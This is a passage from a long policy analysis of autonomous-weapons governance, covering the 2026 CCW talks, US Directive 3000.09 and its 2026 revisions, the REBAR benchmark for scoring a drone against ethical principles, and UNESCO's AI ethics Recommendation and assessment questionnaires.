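|---|---|---|
| 12 km², 40 minutes | 24 | 11% |
| 12 km², 2 hours | 72 | 30% |
| 120 km², 40 minutes | 240 | 70% |

The drone is equally accurate in all three rows. The calculation assumes that the drone's errors are independent, which is optimistic, since a drone that mistakes one lorry carrying a long pipe for a tank will probably make the same mistake with the next such lorry. An engineer can estimate the error rate and a planner can work out the traffic, but IHL doesn't set a percentage at which the risk of a mistake becomes unlawful. One reviewer may accept an 11% risk to stop an armoured column, while another may reject the same risk when the target is a parked tank.

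The measure on deactivation is weak because it leaves "timely" open to interpretation. A drone travelling at 50 metres a second covers half a kilometre in ten seconds, so even a short delay could matter near a village. The draft also joined the options with "and/or", so a weapon that nobody can recall would satisfy the measure by destroying itself after two hours.

Turkey put on record its view that the measure on changes to the mission does not preclude autonomous functions, including self-protection and navigation, within limits that a human has already authorised. On this reading, the drone could presumably detour 300 metres around an air-defence battery. "Self-protection" could also cover firing at the battery, which is a much more serious matter.

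Legal reviewers can at least practise on shared cases. The *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis* (2026), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, describes realistic situations in which forces might use autonomous weapons. UNIDIR ran four workshops on such scenarios during the final session, with questions about compliance with IHL. If reviewers from ten countries answered the same questions about the circling drone, their disagreements would show which terms need a number or a definition.

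### What the parties and the Red Cross want

The ICRC wants a legally binding instrument that adds specific prohibitions to existing law. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it accepted the July draft as a strong basis for negotiation but asked for two additions, including a ban on autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or otherwise aimed at people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including on soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also fears that police forces, criminals and armed groups would acquire them.

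The other addition limited targets to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars, whose status does not depend on how they are being used. A civilian bus that carries troops becomes a military objective through its use, but loses that status when it goes back to carrying civilians, which could happen before the weapon strikes.

Both proposals are much easier to test than "human judgement and control". A technician could put heated dummies in front of a weapon and see whether it attacks them, and a reviewer could compare its list of targets with a list of military equipment. The proposals would also prohibit some uses that existing law may allow. In December, *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog, 2026) renewed the call for a ban on anti-personnel systems.

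Support for negotiations grew during the talks. In September 2025 Brazil, speaking for 42 states, called the draft a "sufficient basis for negotiations" (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). By August 2026 the campaign Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the text, 66 of them parties to the Convention. Those 66 are a narrow majority of the 128 parties, but under the consensus rule a majority cannot open negotiations. Austria wants a protocol to "draw the line between the acceptable and the unacceptable", and argues that without legal clarity each country will interpret the law differently.

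Russia told the preparatory meeting in September that IHL already applies fully to weapons that use AI, and that it saw no "convincing arguments" for further restrictions or prohibitions. It believes autonomous weapons have big advantages that could reduce the harm their use causes. Russia agrees that human control is important for compliance, but wants each state to choose the forms and methods. The United States prefers voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions. Its own military directive covers weapons that select and engage targets without further human intervention.

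Turkey joined the consensus but recorded its own interpretation of the text. It understands "must" as referring only to duties that each state already has. Turkey is not a party to the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that requires legal reviews of new weapons, so on its reading "must" does not oblige it to follow that rule. Turkey also does not accept that the references to control and human judgement create a new legal standard, or that anyone may use the report to demand source code or training data. It opposes any use of the group's work as a step towards a binding instrument.

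### The mandate for 2027 and 2028

The Convention's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva in November 2026 and finished on Saturday the 21st, a day late. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted to negotiate a binding protocol. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots reported its count in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but Jurist described the 98 as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one.

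The United States and Russia opposed a treaty mandate, so the conference instead instructed the expert group to elaborate an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. After drafting it, the group is to recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The new mandate is an advance, because the group could previously only formulate "elements". Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called it a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate", and Stop Killer Robots criticised the decision as diluted.

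UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026. In den Bosch said in March that this deadline would realistically be missed, ThePrint reported.

### What vague wording made possible, and its cost

Vague wording probably helped the parties agree. The July draft omitted the proposals that would have set the clearest tests for a weapon, the ban on targeting people and the limit to military objectives by nature, even though the ICRC had supported them for years. Russia and Austria can both endorse "control" because Russia expects to decide for itself what the word requires, while Austria expects a later protocol to specify this.

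The text's lack of legal force also made agreement easier. Portugal argued that delegations could be flexible because they were "not negotiating a treaty", and France made a similar point. Governments can agree on precise text, as they did when they accepted an exact braking formula in the UN's vehicle forum, but no single state has a veto there. In the weapons talks, any of the 128 parties can block an exact figure.

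The lack of numerical limits mainly harms people near the weapons. One army may confine its drone to 12 square kilometres for 40 minutes and another may send the same model over 1,200 square kilometres for two days, and both can report that they have limited its area and duration. If the second army's drone then hit a civilian bus, the victims' families could not point to a figure that the army had exceeded. Armies write exact requirements when they buy weapons. A notice on the talks' web page, run by UNODA (2026), describes procurement as the phase in which states specify how humans and machines will interact, but outsiders seldom see these specifications.

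The expert group could make the measures testable without setting the same area limit for deserts and cities. A protocol could require commanders to enter a maximum area, duration and number of attacks before each launch. The weapon would have to stop attacking within, say, five seconds of reaching any of these limits, and keep a record. An engineer could test this on a range, and an investigator could compare the record with the orders after a strike. A reckless commander could still enter 1,200 square kilometres, but the investigator could identify that commander from the name on the order.

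## Military AI principles and an attempt to score a drone against them, 2020 to 2026

The United States adopted five ethical principles for military AI in February 2020, and Britain published five of its own in June 2022. A defence ministry can order its staff to follow its principles and refuse to buy weapons that do not comply, whereas diplomats in Geneva can only ask armies to follow the guiding principles agreed there. In May 2026 a research team funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, published a method for scoring a drone against the American principles.

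### Five American principles and five British ones

An advisory board of technology executives and academics proposed the American principles in 2019. The table lists them in shortened wording from the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), with the nearest British principle for each.

| American principle | What it requires | Nearest British principle |
|---|---|---|
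| Responsible | Staff use appropriate judgement and care, and remain responsible for the AI | Responsibility |
| Equitable | The department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias | Bias and harm mitigation |
| Traceable | The relevant staff understand the technology, and can audit its methods, data and design | Understanding |
| Reliable | The AI has well-defined uses, and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness within them | Reliability |
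| Governable | The AI can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people can disengage or deactivate it if it misbehaves | None of its own, though "responsibility" calls for defined means of human control |

The remaining British principle, human-centricity, requires the ministry to consider a system's good and bad effects on people throughout its life.

None of the ten principles sets a limit. "Governable" comes closest to a behavioural rule, because an engineer can order a drone to disengage and see whether it does. But the principle does not specify how quickly the drone must respond, and someone first has to notice that the drone is misbehaving.

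In November 2024 Britain's Ministry of Defence issued internal rules, JSP 936, for putting its AI principles into practice. Each main branch of the ministry must appoint a senior officer responsible for its use of AI. Project teams must assess the ethical risks of their systems, and riskier projects need approval from more senior people. Like Canada's directive on automated decisions, the rules mostly require teams to record their assessments and refer decisions to others. A team that buys software to find landmines in aerial photographs must show that it is reliable, but the principles do not specify whether it may miss 2% of the mines. The acceptable miss rate depends on whether soldiers will use the results to choose a route for an armoured vehicle or to declare a school playground safe.

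### The review in Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in January 2023, partly to take account of the principles. The Arms Control Association, an American research group, found the new version "remarkably similar" to the old one at first reading. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that Michael Horowitz, whose office led the revision, called it "not a major policy change" and pointed out that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon.

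The directive relies on approval by senior officials rather than on prohibitions. An autonomous weapon normally needs approval twice, before formal development and again before the armed forces may put it into service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, must approve it both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve it the first time, and the under secretary for acquisition the second.

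An army that wanted a drone to circle over an area and attack tanks by itself would have to go through both stages. At the first stage, the three officials would check that the design lets commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They would also check that the drone stays within the time and area its commander intended, that it breaks off or asks for instructions if it can't, and that the design accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets. The army would need a preliminary legal review and plans for testing the drone and complying with the five principles. At the second stage, the officials would look at test results, training, and whether engineers can reprogram the drone quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. The army would have to repeat both reviews if it later wanted the drone to attack boats as well and this change went substantially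 beyond the earlier approval.

Several kinds of weapon are exempt from senior review, including operator-supervised guns that shoot down missiles aimed at crewed ships, and missiles that engage only targets an operator has selected. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the directive does not make clear what an "appropriate level" of judgement is or who determines it. It also noted that a 2019 congressional report identified no weapon that had gone through the senior review in the directive's first seven years. The review may have deterred doubtful proposals, or the exemptions may have covered nearly everything the armed forces wanted to build.

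Officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. In June 2026 one said that a human operator "has always been in the loop" under the directive, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. But it covers weapons that need no "further intervention by an operator" once activated, and provides a procedure for approving them.

The directive also orders the research chief and the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer to jointly formulate "concrete, testable requirements" for implementing the five principles, which is rare in ethical frameworks. The research chief must also oversee work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. The directive itself includes neither the requirements nor the thresholds. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, but gives no figure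 for those levels.

### The changes of 2026

On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued a new AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon. Under a heading that rejects "Utopian Idealism", the strategy redefines "responsible AI" in terms of the models the department buys, which must be free of ideological "tuning" and of suppliers' usage policies that may limit lawful military applications. Officials had until 9 April to set benchmarks for model objectivity and until 8 July to add the words "any lawful use" to contracts for AI services.

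In the 2020 principles, "responsible" described how the Pentagon's own staff should behave, but the new definition mainly restricts suppliers. If a company lets the army plan supply routes with its model but forbids using the model to select people for attack, the new wording would require it to drop the restriction or lose the contract. The democratic argument for this change is that voters can remove a government but have no say in a company's terms of service. But the change removes a check that applied even where the law set no limits, and the law of war sets few definite limits on autonomy. The contracts do not exempt anyone from Directive 3000.09, so an autonomous weapon that uses the company's model would still need the directive's two reviews.

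The strategy also instructs the department to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly may waive requirements not set by statute. The five principles and the directive's review are not set by statute, so the board could apparently waive parts of both, although the strategy mentions neither.

On 5 June President Trump ordered a revision of the directive itself. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an update and required annual reviews after that. A week after the memorandum appeared, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth about the dangers of a rapid update, especially one that compressed testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force.

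The update was still pending on 24 July, when Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the definitions needed updating because nobody could agree on what "autonomous weapons" meant. By early December, three months after the deadline, there was still no public sign of a new version. A 2023 law requires the Pentagon to notify Congress's defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, but not to tell the public, so the Pentagon could have changed it without an announcement. On the public record, the 2023 text remains in force.

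The five principles remain in effect because the 2023 text reproduces them and requires AI in weapons to be consistent with them. The January strategy and the June memorandum neither mention nor repeal them. However, the strategy orders the chief digital and AI officer to align all existing AI guidance with it, so the principles are now less secure.

The memorandum also has its own list, under which military AI should be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as being able to monitor a system's operation and results and take corrective action, which covers much of the "governable" principle. Commanders remain accountable, as under the "responsible" principle. The ban on embedding "ideological bias" is narrower than the "equitable" principle, which would also cover, for example, a camera that recognises women less reliably than men. The memorandum has no close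 equivalent of "traceable". The introduction to an assessment by Nguyen and Horowitz for the Council on Foreign Relations, a research institute, notes that the memorandum places accountability in the military chain of command and not with external regulators.

Congress could write some of these rules into law, and the Barrier Removal Board could not then waive them. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported that a Senate panel had taken a first step toward this.

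### How REBAR breaks a principle into observables

*REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026), short for "Reference Ethical Benchmark for Autonomy Readiness", proposed a way to test by simulation whether a given drone complies with an ethical principle. Since 2024 DARPA has run a programme called ASIMOV to measure how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready an autonomous system is to deal with it. Diller and colleagues measure the same two things. They acknowledge DARPA's funding without naming a programme, but Kitware, a software company that employs several of them, is an ASIMOV contractor.

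REBAR breaks each of the five American principles down into key attributes, then behaviours, then observables. A key attribute, such as object detection, is a criterion that testers can apply to a particular mission. A behaviour is something the system should do, such as detecting the objects that matter for its task. An observable is a quantity recorded during a test run as evidence for or against a principle, such as whether a drone detected one particular vehicle. For a drone that searches for military equipment, the team wrote 43 key attributes, 121 behaviours and 135 observables. A key attribute can count towards several principles.

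A test then has four steps:

1. The tester describes the mission and the scene in ordinary language, for instance one or two vehicles 20 to 40 metres away. A language model turns the description into settings for a simulator.
2. Another program varies the settings, and can produce tens of thousands of versions of the scene.
3. The drone's own software flies each version in the simulator, which records what it detects and decides.
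4. A scoring program marks each observable as passed or failed and combines the results.

The pass mark can be low. In the paper's example, the drone passes if it detects a vehicle in half of the camera frames that show it. Detecting it in 90% of those frames would add only 1.6 points to the score.

The score for passing depends on how difficult the conditions were. The paper's example for recognising vehicles rates four conditions on a scale from 10 to 100. Suppose the drone flies five hours before noon at 3,000 metres, in level 2 fog and level 1 rain. The hour rates between 60 and 70, the altitude just over 50, the fog 30 and the rain 20. The difficulty is the lowest rating, 20.

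Diller and colleagues take the minimum so that a success doesn't certify the drone for more than it has demonstrated. A drone that recognises a lorry through thick fog on a dry day has not shown that it can do so in heavy rain. But the minimum gives a misleading picture of failures. A flight in the thickest fog, at 6,000 metres and eight hours from noon, gets a rating of 10 if it isn't raining, the same as a flight at noon in clear air at 500 metres. If the drone fails both, the record shows two failures at the lowest level of difficulty, although most pilots would excuse the first.

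### Two flights and a score of 40

The paper includes a small worked example with two flights, three observables, two behaviours and one key attribute. The descriptions of the observables below are invented, but the numbers come from the paper.

| | Difficulty | Flight 1 | Flight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a parked civilian van | 30 | Pass | Fail |
| Recognise a camouflaged radar | 80 | Pass | Pass |
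| Report the radar's position | 50 | Pass | Pass |
| First behaviour (van and radar) | | 30, the lower of 30 and 80 | 80, the only pass |
| Second behaviour (position) | | 50 | 50 |
| Key attribute (both behaviours) | | 30, the lower of 30 and 50 | 50, the lower of 80 and 50 |
| Confidence | | 3 of 3 (100%) | 2 of 3 (66.7%) |

The final score is the average of 30 and 50, or 40. The final confidence is the average of 100% and 66.7%, or 83.3%.

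The drone scored higher on the second flight because it failed to recognise the civilian van. A failed observable is left out of the calculation, so the 30 no longer lowers the score. A drone that recognised the van on both flights would score 30 with 100% confidence, while one that failed both times would score 50 with 66.7% confidence. An official who ranked the two drones by score would buy the one that failed.

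Diller and colleagues chose this method so that the score reflects the difficulty of what the drone achieved and the confidence reflects how often the drone failed. The two figures are informative together, but people comparing products tend to want one number. A testable requirement based on REBAR would therefore have to set a minimum for both, such as a score of at least 30 with at least 95% confidence. Only the drone that always recognises the van would meet that requirement.

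The paper also calculates confidence in two inconsistent ways. Its formula counts the parts directly below each node that have a score. On the second flight both behaviours have a score, so the formula would give the key attribute a confidence of 2 of 2, or 100%, and the final figure would also be 100%. The worked example counts observables instead, which gives 2 of 3. The example's method is clearly better, because the formula's result would not reflect the missed van at all.

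In REBAR, "confidence" means a success rate, unlike the statistical confidence in the care robot camera example, which depends on the number of trials. A drone that passes everything on its only flight has 100% confidence in REBAR's sense, but one flight is weak evidence about the next.

### The trial with a simulated drone

Diller and colleagues tried the method on a four-rotor drone that searches an area for military equipment, such as a mobile radar, and reports what it finds. The drone flies to the location given in an intelligence report, then searches in parallel lines. It marks a target once it has detected the object with enough confidence, seen it from several angles and given it the same label in successive frames.

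The researchers generated 215 configurations of the scene, with 12 levels of difficulty. They varied the direction of approach, how well the target was concealed, the number of civilians and how close they were. The values listed in the paper allow only 72 combinations, so the configurations must also have differed in some other way, or some were repeats. The researchers reported scores on five of the 43 key attributes, at eight of the 12 levels.

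The drone classified civilians, enemy forces and other objects well and usually accomplished its mission. But it often marked targets when civilian bystanders were nearby, even in configurations rated low in difficulty. Diller and colleagues conclude that the drone should not operate where civilians are likely to be present.

This result is useful because the drone would have passed a test that measured only recognition and mission success. The drone probably had no rule for holding back around civilians, since none of the listed conditions for marking a target concerns bystanders. Even perfect recognition of a civilian would then not have changed its behaviour, and the developers could have found the missing rule by reading their own specification. A test of this kind would be more valuable for a system that has learned its behaviour from examples, because there may be no such specification.

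A low difficulty rating means only that at least one condition in the scene was easy. The paper prints the rating table for recognising vehicles but not the one for restraint near bystanders. If the restraint table includes concealment, a scene with a fully visible target and civilians right beside it might be rated easy, even though the decision not to mark the target would matter most there.

The trial was also small, with 215 configurations across 12 levels, or about 18 flights per level on average. Passing all 18 would support, with 95% statistical confidence, a success rate of at least about 85%. Eighteen flights are enough to expose a drone that often fails near civilians, but far too few to certify that a drone rarely fails there. The team tested only one drone, so the trial doesn't show whether REBAR would rank a careful drone above a reckless one.

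### The judgements inside the score

Diller and colleagues describe the benchmark as objective and repeatable. It is repeatable because two laboratories using the same settings and software should get much the same score. Its objectivity is more doubtful because the score depends on many decisions people make beforehand.

In the table for recognising vehicles, all four conditions that make up the "ethical difficulty" affect how well the drone can see. Fog makes mistakes more likely, and a mistake can kill someone. But some of the hardest ethical problems in war arise in perfect visibility. A soldier who has dropped his rifle may be surrendering or reaching for a grenade, and an ambulance may be carrying wounded men or ammunition. The table would give either scene the lowest difficulty rating at noon, in clear air and at 500 metres. The trial's own variables, especially the number and closeness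 of civilians, are more relevant to the ethical problem.

Users may also adjust the rating tables. This is sensible, since rain affects a radar less than a camera, but it lets someone change the score without changing the drone. If a manufacturer raised the rating for light rain from 20 to 40, fog would become the lowest-rated condition in the first example, and the same flight would score 30 instead of 20. An authority that relied on REBAR would need to set the tables itself and publish them.

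The division into 43 attributes and 121 behaviours is also a judgement. Another team could reasonably divide "equitable" differently, or decide that restraint near bystanders matters more than the rest. The scoring method gives that restraint no extra weight, so in a combined score, a failure to protect bystanders lowers the confidence by the same amount as a failure to report a position.

Several of the American principles are duties of people, so a drone's behaviour is at best indirect evidence of whether those duties are met. The examples in the table are illustrations and do not come from REBAR's list.

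| Principle | What a simulated flight could show | What it would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | Whether the drone keeps to the limits its operator set | Whether the operator took care in setting them |
| Equitable | Whether it recognises bystanders in wheelchairs as often as others | Whether the department took deliberate steps against bias |
| Traceable | Whether its log gives a reason for each decision | Whether anyone on the staff understands the log |
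| Reliable | How often it succeeds in the simulated conditions | How it performs with a worn motor or a muddy lens |
| Governable | Whether its software stops when it receives the command | Whether the physical off-switch works |

To score a drone on "responsible", an evaluator would have to test its crew. An exercise could include school buses among the proposed targets to see whether the crew rejects them, just as deliberately wrong recommendations could test a company's reviewers.

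Diller and colleagues acknowledge some of these limits, noting that a simulation cannot measure how reliable a hardware kill switch is, or how well a drone physically withstands an opponent's attempts to manipulate it. The kill switch is central to "governable", so a high score on that principle would need a separate test of the real machine. They also say that writing the observables, and the software that extracts them from the simulator's logs, is very laborious. The work requires people who know both robotics and the military task. Generative AI might do part of it, but the researchers say that keeping its output tied to the facts of the mission is an unsolved problem.

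### An ethics board that interprets the principles

*From AI Ethics Principles to Practices* (Taddeo, Blanchard and Thomas, 2024), which REBAR cites as one of its foundations, proposes a different method. An independent, multidisciplinary ethics board interprets the principles, with the British defence principles used as the example. The board first decides how finely to divide an AI system's life into stages, such as purchase, design, testing, use and retirement. It then works out what each principle requires at each stage. Lastly, it sets criteria for balancing the principles when they conflict, depending on the system's purpose and the context.

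Such a board might first ask whether REBAR's requirement about bystanders is the right one, which is a question of validation that simulated flights cannot answer. The simulated drone searches and reports, and a person could still decide what to do with the report. If the drone doesn't report a radar because a family is standing beside it, the commander isn't told about the family either. The commander may then learn of the radar from another source and attack it without knowing that civilians are there. It might be safer for the drone to mark the radar and attach a warning, so that the commander can wait until the family has left.

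If the board kept the original requirement, it would have to define "near". Suppose the drone finds 200 radars, 12 with a civilian within 50 metres and another 28 with a civilian between 50 and 100 metres away (invented figures). The drone would withhold 12 reports under a 50-metre limit and 40, a fifth of the total, under a 100-metre limit. With the wider limit, the army may lose aircraft to radars it did not know about. REBAR can measure how reliably the drone keeps to either limit, but someone has to choose between them. If a board chose, it would at least have to give reasons that a minister or a parliamentary committee could dispute.

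The board's answers would be less repeatable than a score, because two boards could defend different readings of the same principle. The board would also need something like REBAR to test whether a drone obeys the rule the board has chosen. Independence may be the hardest condition to meet in defence, because the members need security clearance and access to secret plans, and the ministry whose weapons they are judging decides who gets both.

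## UNESCO's Recommendation and the principles of other UN agencies, 2021 to 2026

In November 2021, 193 states adopted UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, far more than had accepted the OECD's principles. The text covers subjects from data protection to museums, and most of it concerns what governments should do. UNESCO later published two questionnaires to help put it into practice, one for assessing countries and one for assessing AI systems.

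### From the experts' draft to adoption

UNESCO's General Conference commissioned the Recommendation in November 2019. The director-general appointed a group of experts in March 2020, and they worked online because of the pandemic. They had an initial version by early May, according to UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2020).

Government representatives then negotiated for ten days in April and June 2021. UNESCO's *Final Report of the Rapporteur* (2021) lists about 300 participants representing 102 member states, so nearly half of the states that later adopted the text had no delegate at the negotiations. The General Conference adopted the text by acclamation, without a recorded vote, on 23 November.

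UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) says states should apply its provisions "on a voluntary basis", including through new legislation where they need it. As with UNESCO's other recommendations, a state's only duties are to submit the text to its authorities and report back. UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023) describes the 193 states as having "signed" the Recommendation, which makes it sound like a treaty, but no state had to sign or ratify anything.

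| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Four values | Human rights and dignity; a flourishing environment; diversity and inclusiveness; peaceful, just and interconnected societies |
| Ten principles | Proportionality and doing no harm; safety and security; fairness and non-discrimination; sustainability; privacy and data protection; human oversight and determination; transparency and explainability; responsibility and accountability; awareness and literacy; adaptive governance that involves all the groups affected |
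| Eleven policy areas | Ethical impact assessment; governance; data; development and international cooperation; environment; gender; culture; education and research; communication and information; economy and labour; health and social well-being |

The policy areas take up most of the document, and most of their paragraphs begin with "Member States should". For example, states should encourage museums to use AI to highlight their collections and fund programmes that bring girls into science and engineering. Both provisions are addressed to states, so a computer program cannot breach them. When principles conflict, for example when explaining a decision would expose someone else's data, the Recommendation calls for assessing the context but does not rank the principles.

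### The passages closest to behavioural rules

A few passages are much more specific.

| Passage, shortened | Who has to act | Is it a behavioural rule? |
|---|---|---|
| As a rule, people should not cede life and death decisions to AI systems. | Anyone using AI | Partly; the exceptions are undefined |
| Humans should always take the final decision on diagnosis and treatment. | States, as regulators | Yes |
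| Nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. | Anyone using AI | Yes, but neither term has a definition |
| Users can easily tell whether they are dealing with a living being or a machine imitating one, can refuse, and can ask for a human. | States, by regulating providers | Yes |
| States develop guidelines on robots in care, toy robots and companion robots. | States | No |

The passage on life and death is hard to apply. When another driver cuts in, an automated car has about a second to brake, which is too little time for a person to make the decision. Read literally, the passage would rule out this emergency braking. The words "as a rule" presumably allow for such cases, but the passage gives no criterion for exceptions, so a government could claim one for an autonomous weapon as well.

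The Recommendation is stricter in health care, where humans should "always" take the final decision. Some insulin pumps adjust a patient's dose every five minutes, and no doctor could approve each change. A workable requirement might be that the pump never exceeds a maximum dose set by a doctor, which an engineer could easily test. But the doctor would then be deciding the limit rather than each dose, which is less than the Recommendation calls for.

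The scope of the ban on mass surveillance depends on what the term means, and the text supports more than one reading. Suppose police cameras at a railway station scan 40,000 faces a day to find 12 wanted people. A civil-liberties group would call this mass surveillance because nearly everyone scanned is under no suspicion. The police could reply that it is not, because they are looking for 12 people and delete every other image within a second.

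The EU's AI Act offers one possible definition of social scoring. It prohibits scoring people on their behaviour or personal traits if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated context, or to treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate. A court could apply this to a city that refuses someone a flat because of unpaid library fines. The definition is narrower than the term "social scoring" alone because it leaves some scores lawful.

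The passage on disclosure also covers machines that imitate animals, such as the robot seal that some care homes use to calm people with dementia. Some residents take it for a live animal. If a test required 95 of 100 residents to recognise it as a machine, the seal would probably fail, although it may help these residents a lot. A manufacturer could pass by testing the seal only on visitors, but that would leave out the users who are easiest to mislead.

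The right to ask for a human could become a testable requirement, as in this example with invented figures. When a user of a benefits chatbot asks for a person between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m., an official must join the conversation within ten minutes in 95% of cases. If the chatbot has 6,000 conversations a day and users ask for a person in 5% of them, officials must take over 300 conversations. At 12 minutes each, that is 60 hours of work a day, enough to occupy eight people full time. The Recommendation leaves the staffing cost, and therefore the time limit, to each state. The requirement also doesn't cover whether the official has the authority to correct a wrong decision, so a user may reach an official within ten minutes and still not get the decision corrected.

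The Recommendation's provisions on robots and children mostly call on states to study how long-term interaction with AI affects young people and to raise awareness of the tendency to treat machines as human. China's 2026 ban on virtual partners and relatives for minors is much more definite, but it settles a question that UNESCO wanted researchers to investigate first.

The Recommendation recognises the need for tests but leaves others to write them. One paragraph calls on states and international organisations to develop standards with "measurable, testable levels of safety and transparency", so that assessors can judge systems objectively. That paragraph does not mention fairness or human oversight, which are harder to measure. Under another, developers should run pre-release tests, in real-world conditions if necessary, on systems that may threaten human rights.

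### A questionnaire for countries

UNESCO presented its Readiness Assessment Methodology at its first global forum on AI ethics, in Prague in December 2022. The methodology is a long questionnaire about a country's ability to carry out the Recommendation, with general questions followed by indicators in five dimensions.

| Dimension | Sample indicators |
|---|---|
| Legal | Does the data-protection law let people delete their data? Is there a special approval process before the government buys AI? |
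| Social and cultural | Gender gap in internet use; training data in all official languages; trust in AI |
| Scientific and educational | Publications on AI ethics per head; university courses that include AI ethics |
| Economic | Share of job advertisements that ask for AI skills; a strategy for AI's effects on jobs |
| Technical and infrastructural | Share of people with electricity; distance in kilometres to the nearest data centre |

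An independent consultant or research organisation carries out the assessment with support from a national team. The team may include officials, academics, companies, civil society groups and UNESCO staff. They produce a report on the country and a plan for improving its laws and institutions. UNESCO does not intend the results as a ranking, and there is no total score.

This is fortunate, because some of the indicators would produce odd rankings. One is the number of AI ethics conferences per head. A country of 400,000 people that holds two a year has five per million inhabitants. India, with about 1.45 billion people, would need more than 7,000 a year to match that rate.

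Many of the legal questions are more useful. They include whether courts and regulators can demand information about how an AI system works, and whether the government tells people when AI profiles them. For most laws and policies, the team must also report whether anyone has assessed how well they work, so a country should not get credit just for having an impressive law that it neglects.

However, a country can answer every question without providing test results for any AI system. Suppose a welfare ministry uses a program that wrongly refuses 3% of eligible applicants born in the country and 9% of those born abroad. If the country had a data-protection law, a national AI strategy with an ethics chapter, fast internet and excellent universities, it could answer accurately and receive a good assessment without anyone having measured the 9% error rate.

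In the 2010s the Dutch tax authority used a risk-scoring program that treated foreign nationality as a warning sign, in a benefits system that wrongly accused more than 20,000 families of fraud. The Netherlands already had a data-protection law, a freedom-of-information law and some of the best internet connections in the world, but its institutions gave little indication of what its software was doing. A candid answer to the question on telling people about profiling might have exposed part of the problem.

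The scandal brought down the government in 2021 and led to closer scrutiny of public algorithms. The research organisation TNO later gathered data on about a hundred indicators for the Dutch assessment, according to TNO Vector's *The Netherlands scores well on UNESCO recommendation for ethical use of AI*. The good result may well reflect real improvements since the scandal. But it covers laws, skills and infrastructure, so the tax authority's current software still has to be tested to find out whether it treats families fairly.

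### A questionnaire for systems

UNESCO's second tool, the *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023), examines a single system. It is mainly for officials who buy AI, though developers can use it too. They should begin the assessment at the design stage and return to it after the system is in use.

The opening part establishes whether the project should go ahead at all. Have officials considered ways of reaching the same goal without an algorithm? Could anyone adapt the system for social scoring or mass surveillance? Who has the least power to influence its development? The second part then covers the principles with questions such as these:

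- **Safety:** How did the team test the system's robustness, and what were the results?
- **Fairness:** Was the system less accurate for some groups than for others?
- **Oversight:** Who can override the system's decisions?
- **Accountability:** How long does it take to review a complaint and correct a decision?

Unlike the country questionnaire, this one calls for test results, but a team can complete it whatever the results are, as with the bias tests in Canada's directive. For example, if an automated telephone line for benefit claims understands 96% of calls from native speakers and 87% of calls from other people (invented figures), the team only has to report the nine-point difference.

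For each principle, the team also lists possible harms and rates them on three four-step scales. Gravity runs from moderate or minor to catastrophic, the chance of repairing the harm from very low to high, and likelihood from low to very high. The guidance explains "low" likelihood as improbable and "very high" as highly probable, without giving percentages. If the telephone line gives wrong advice to 2% of 200,000 callers a year, the harm is improbable for any one caller, but about 4,000 callers a year will suffer it, so one team could reasonably tick "low" and another "very high". UNESCO acknowledges that severity ratings depend partly on the "arbitrary judgement of project teams".

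The guidance on the scales gives no rule for combining them and sets no level at which a team must abandon the project. The team itself describes the extreme cases in which it would switch the system off. Unlike UNESCO's tool, Canada's impact assessment triggers fixed duties, but it also gives departments a reason to pursue a better score.

The assessment is most useful when a buyer turns the answers into contract requirements. UNESCO suggests sending parts of the questionnaire to bidders and adding requirements to the contract where the answers reveal a problem. An official could require the telephone line to understand at least 93% of calls from each group, in a test of 1,000 calls per group, and the ministry could withhold payment if the supplier failed. This requirement would still not cover the whole principle, because a caller with a stammer belongs to neither group and the line may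 misunderstand him every time.

Suppliers have an interest in giving reassuring answers, so a ministry would need its own tests or an outside auditor. Publishing the answers would also help, because journalists and researchers could challenge them, but the tool only encourages government bodies to publish.

### Chile, India and the number of countries

When UNESCO published the country methodology, it planned to help more than 50 countries, according to ITEdgeNews' *UNESCO to support more than 50 countries in designing ethical AI policy*. By 2025 it counted more than 70, including those that had started an assessment but not finished it. The number measures how many governments were willing to take part, but most of the systems they use may not have changed.

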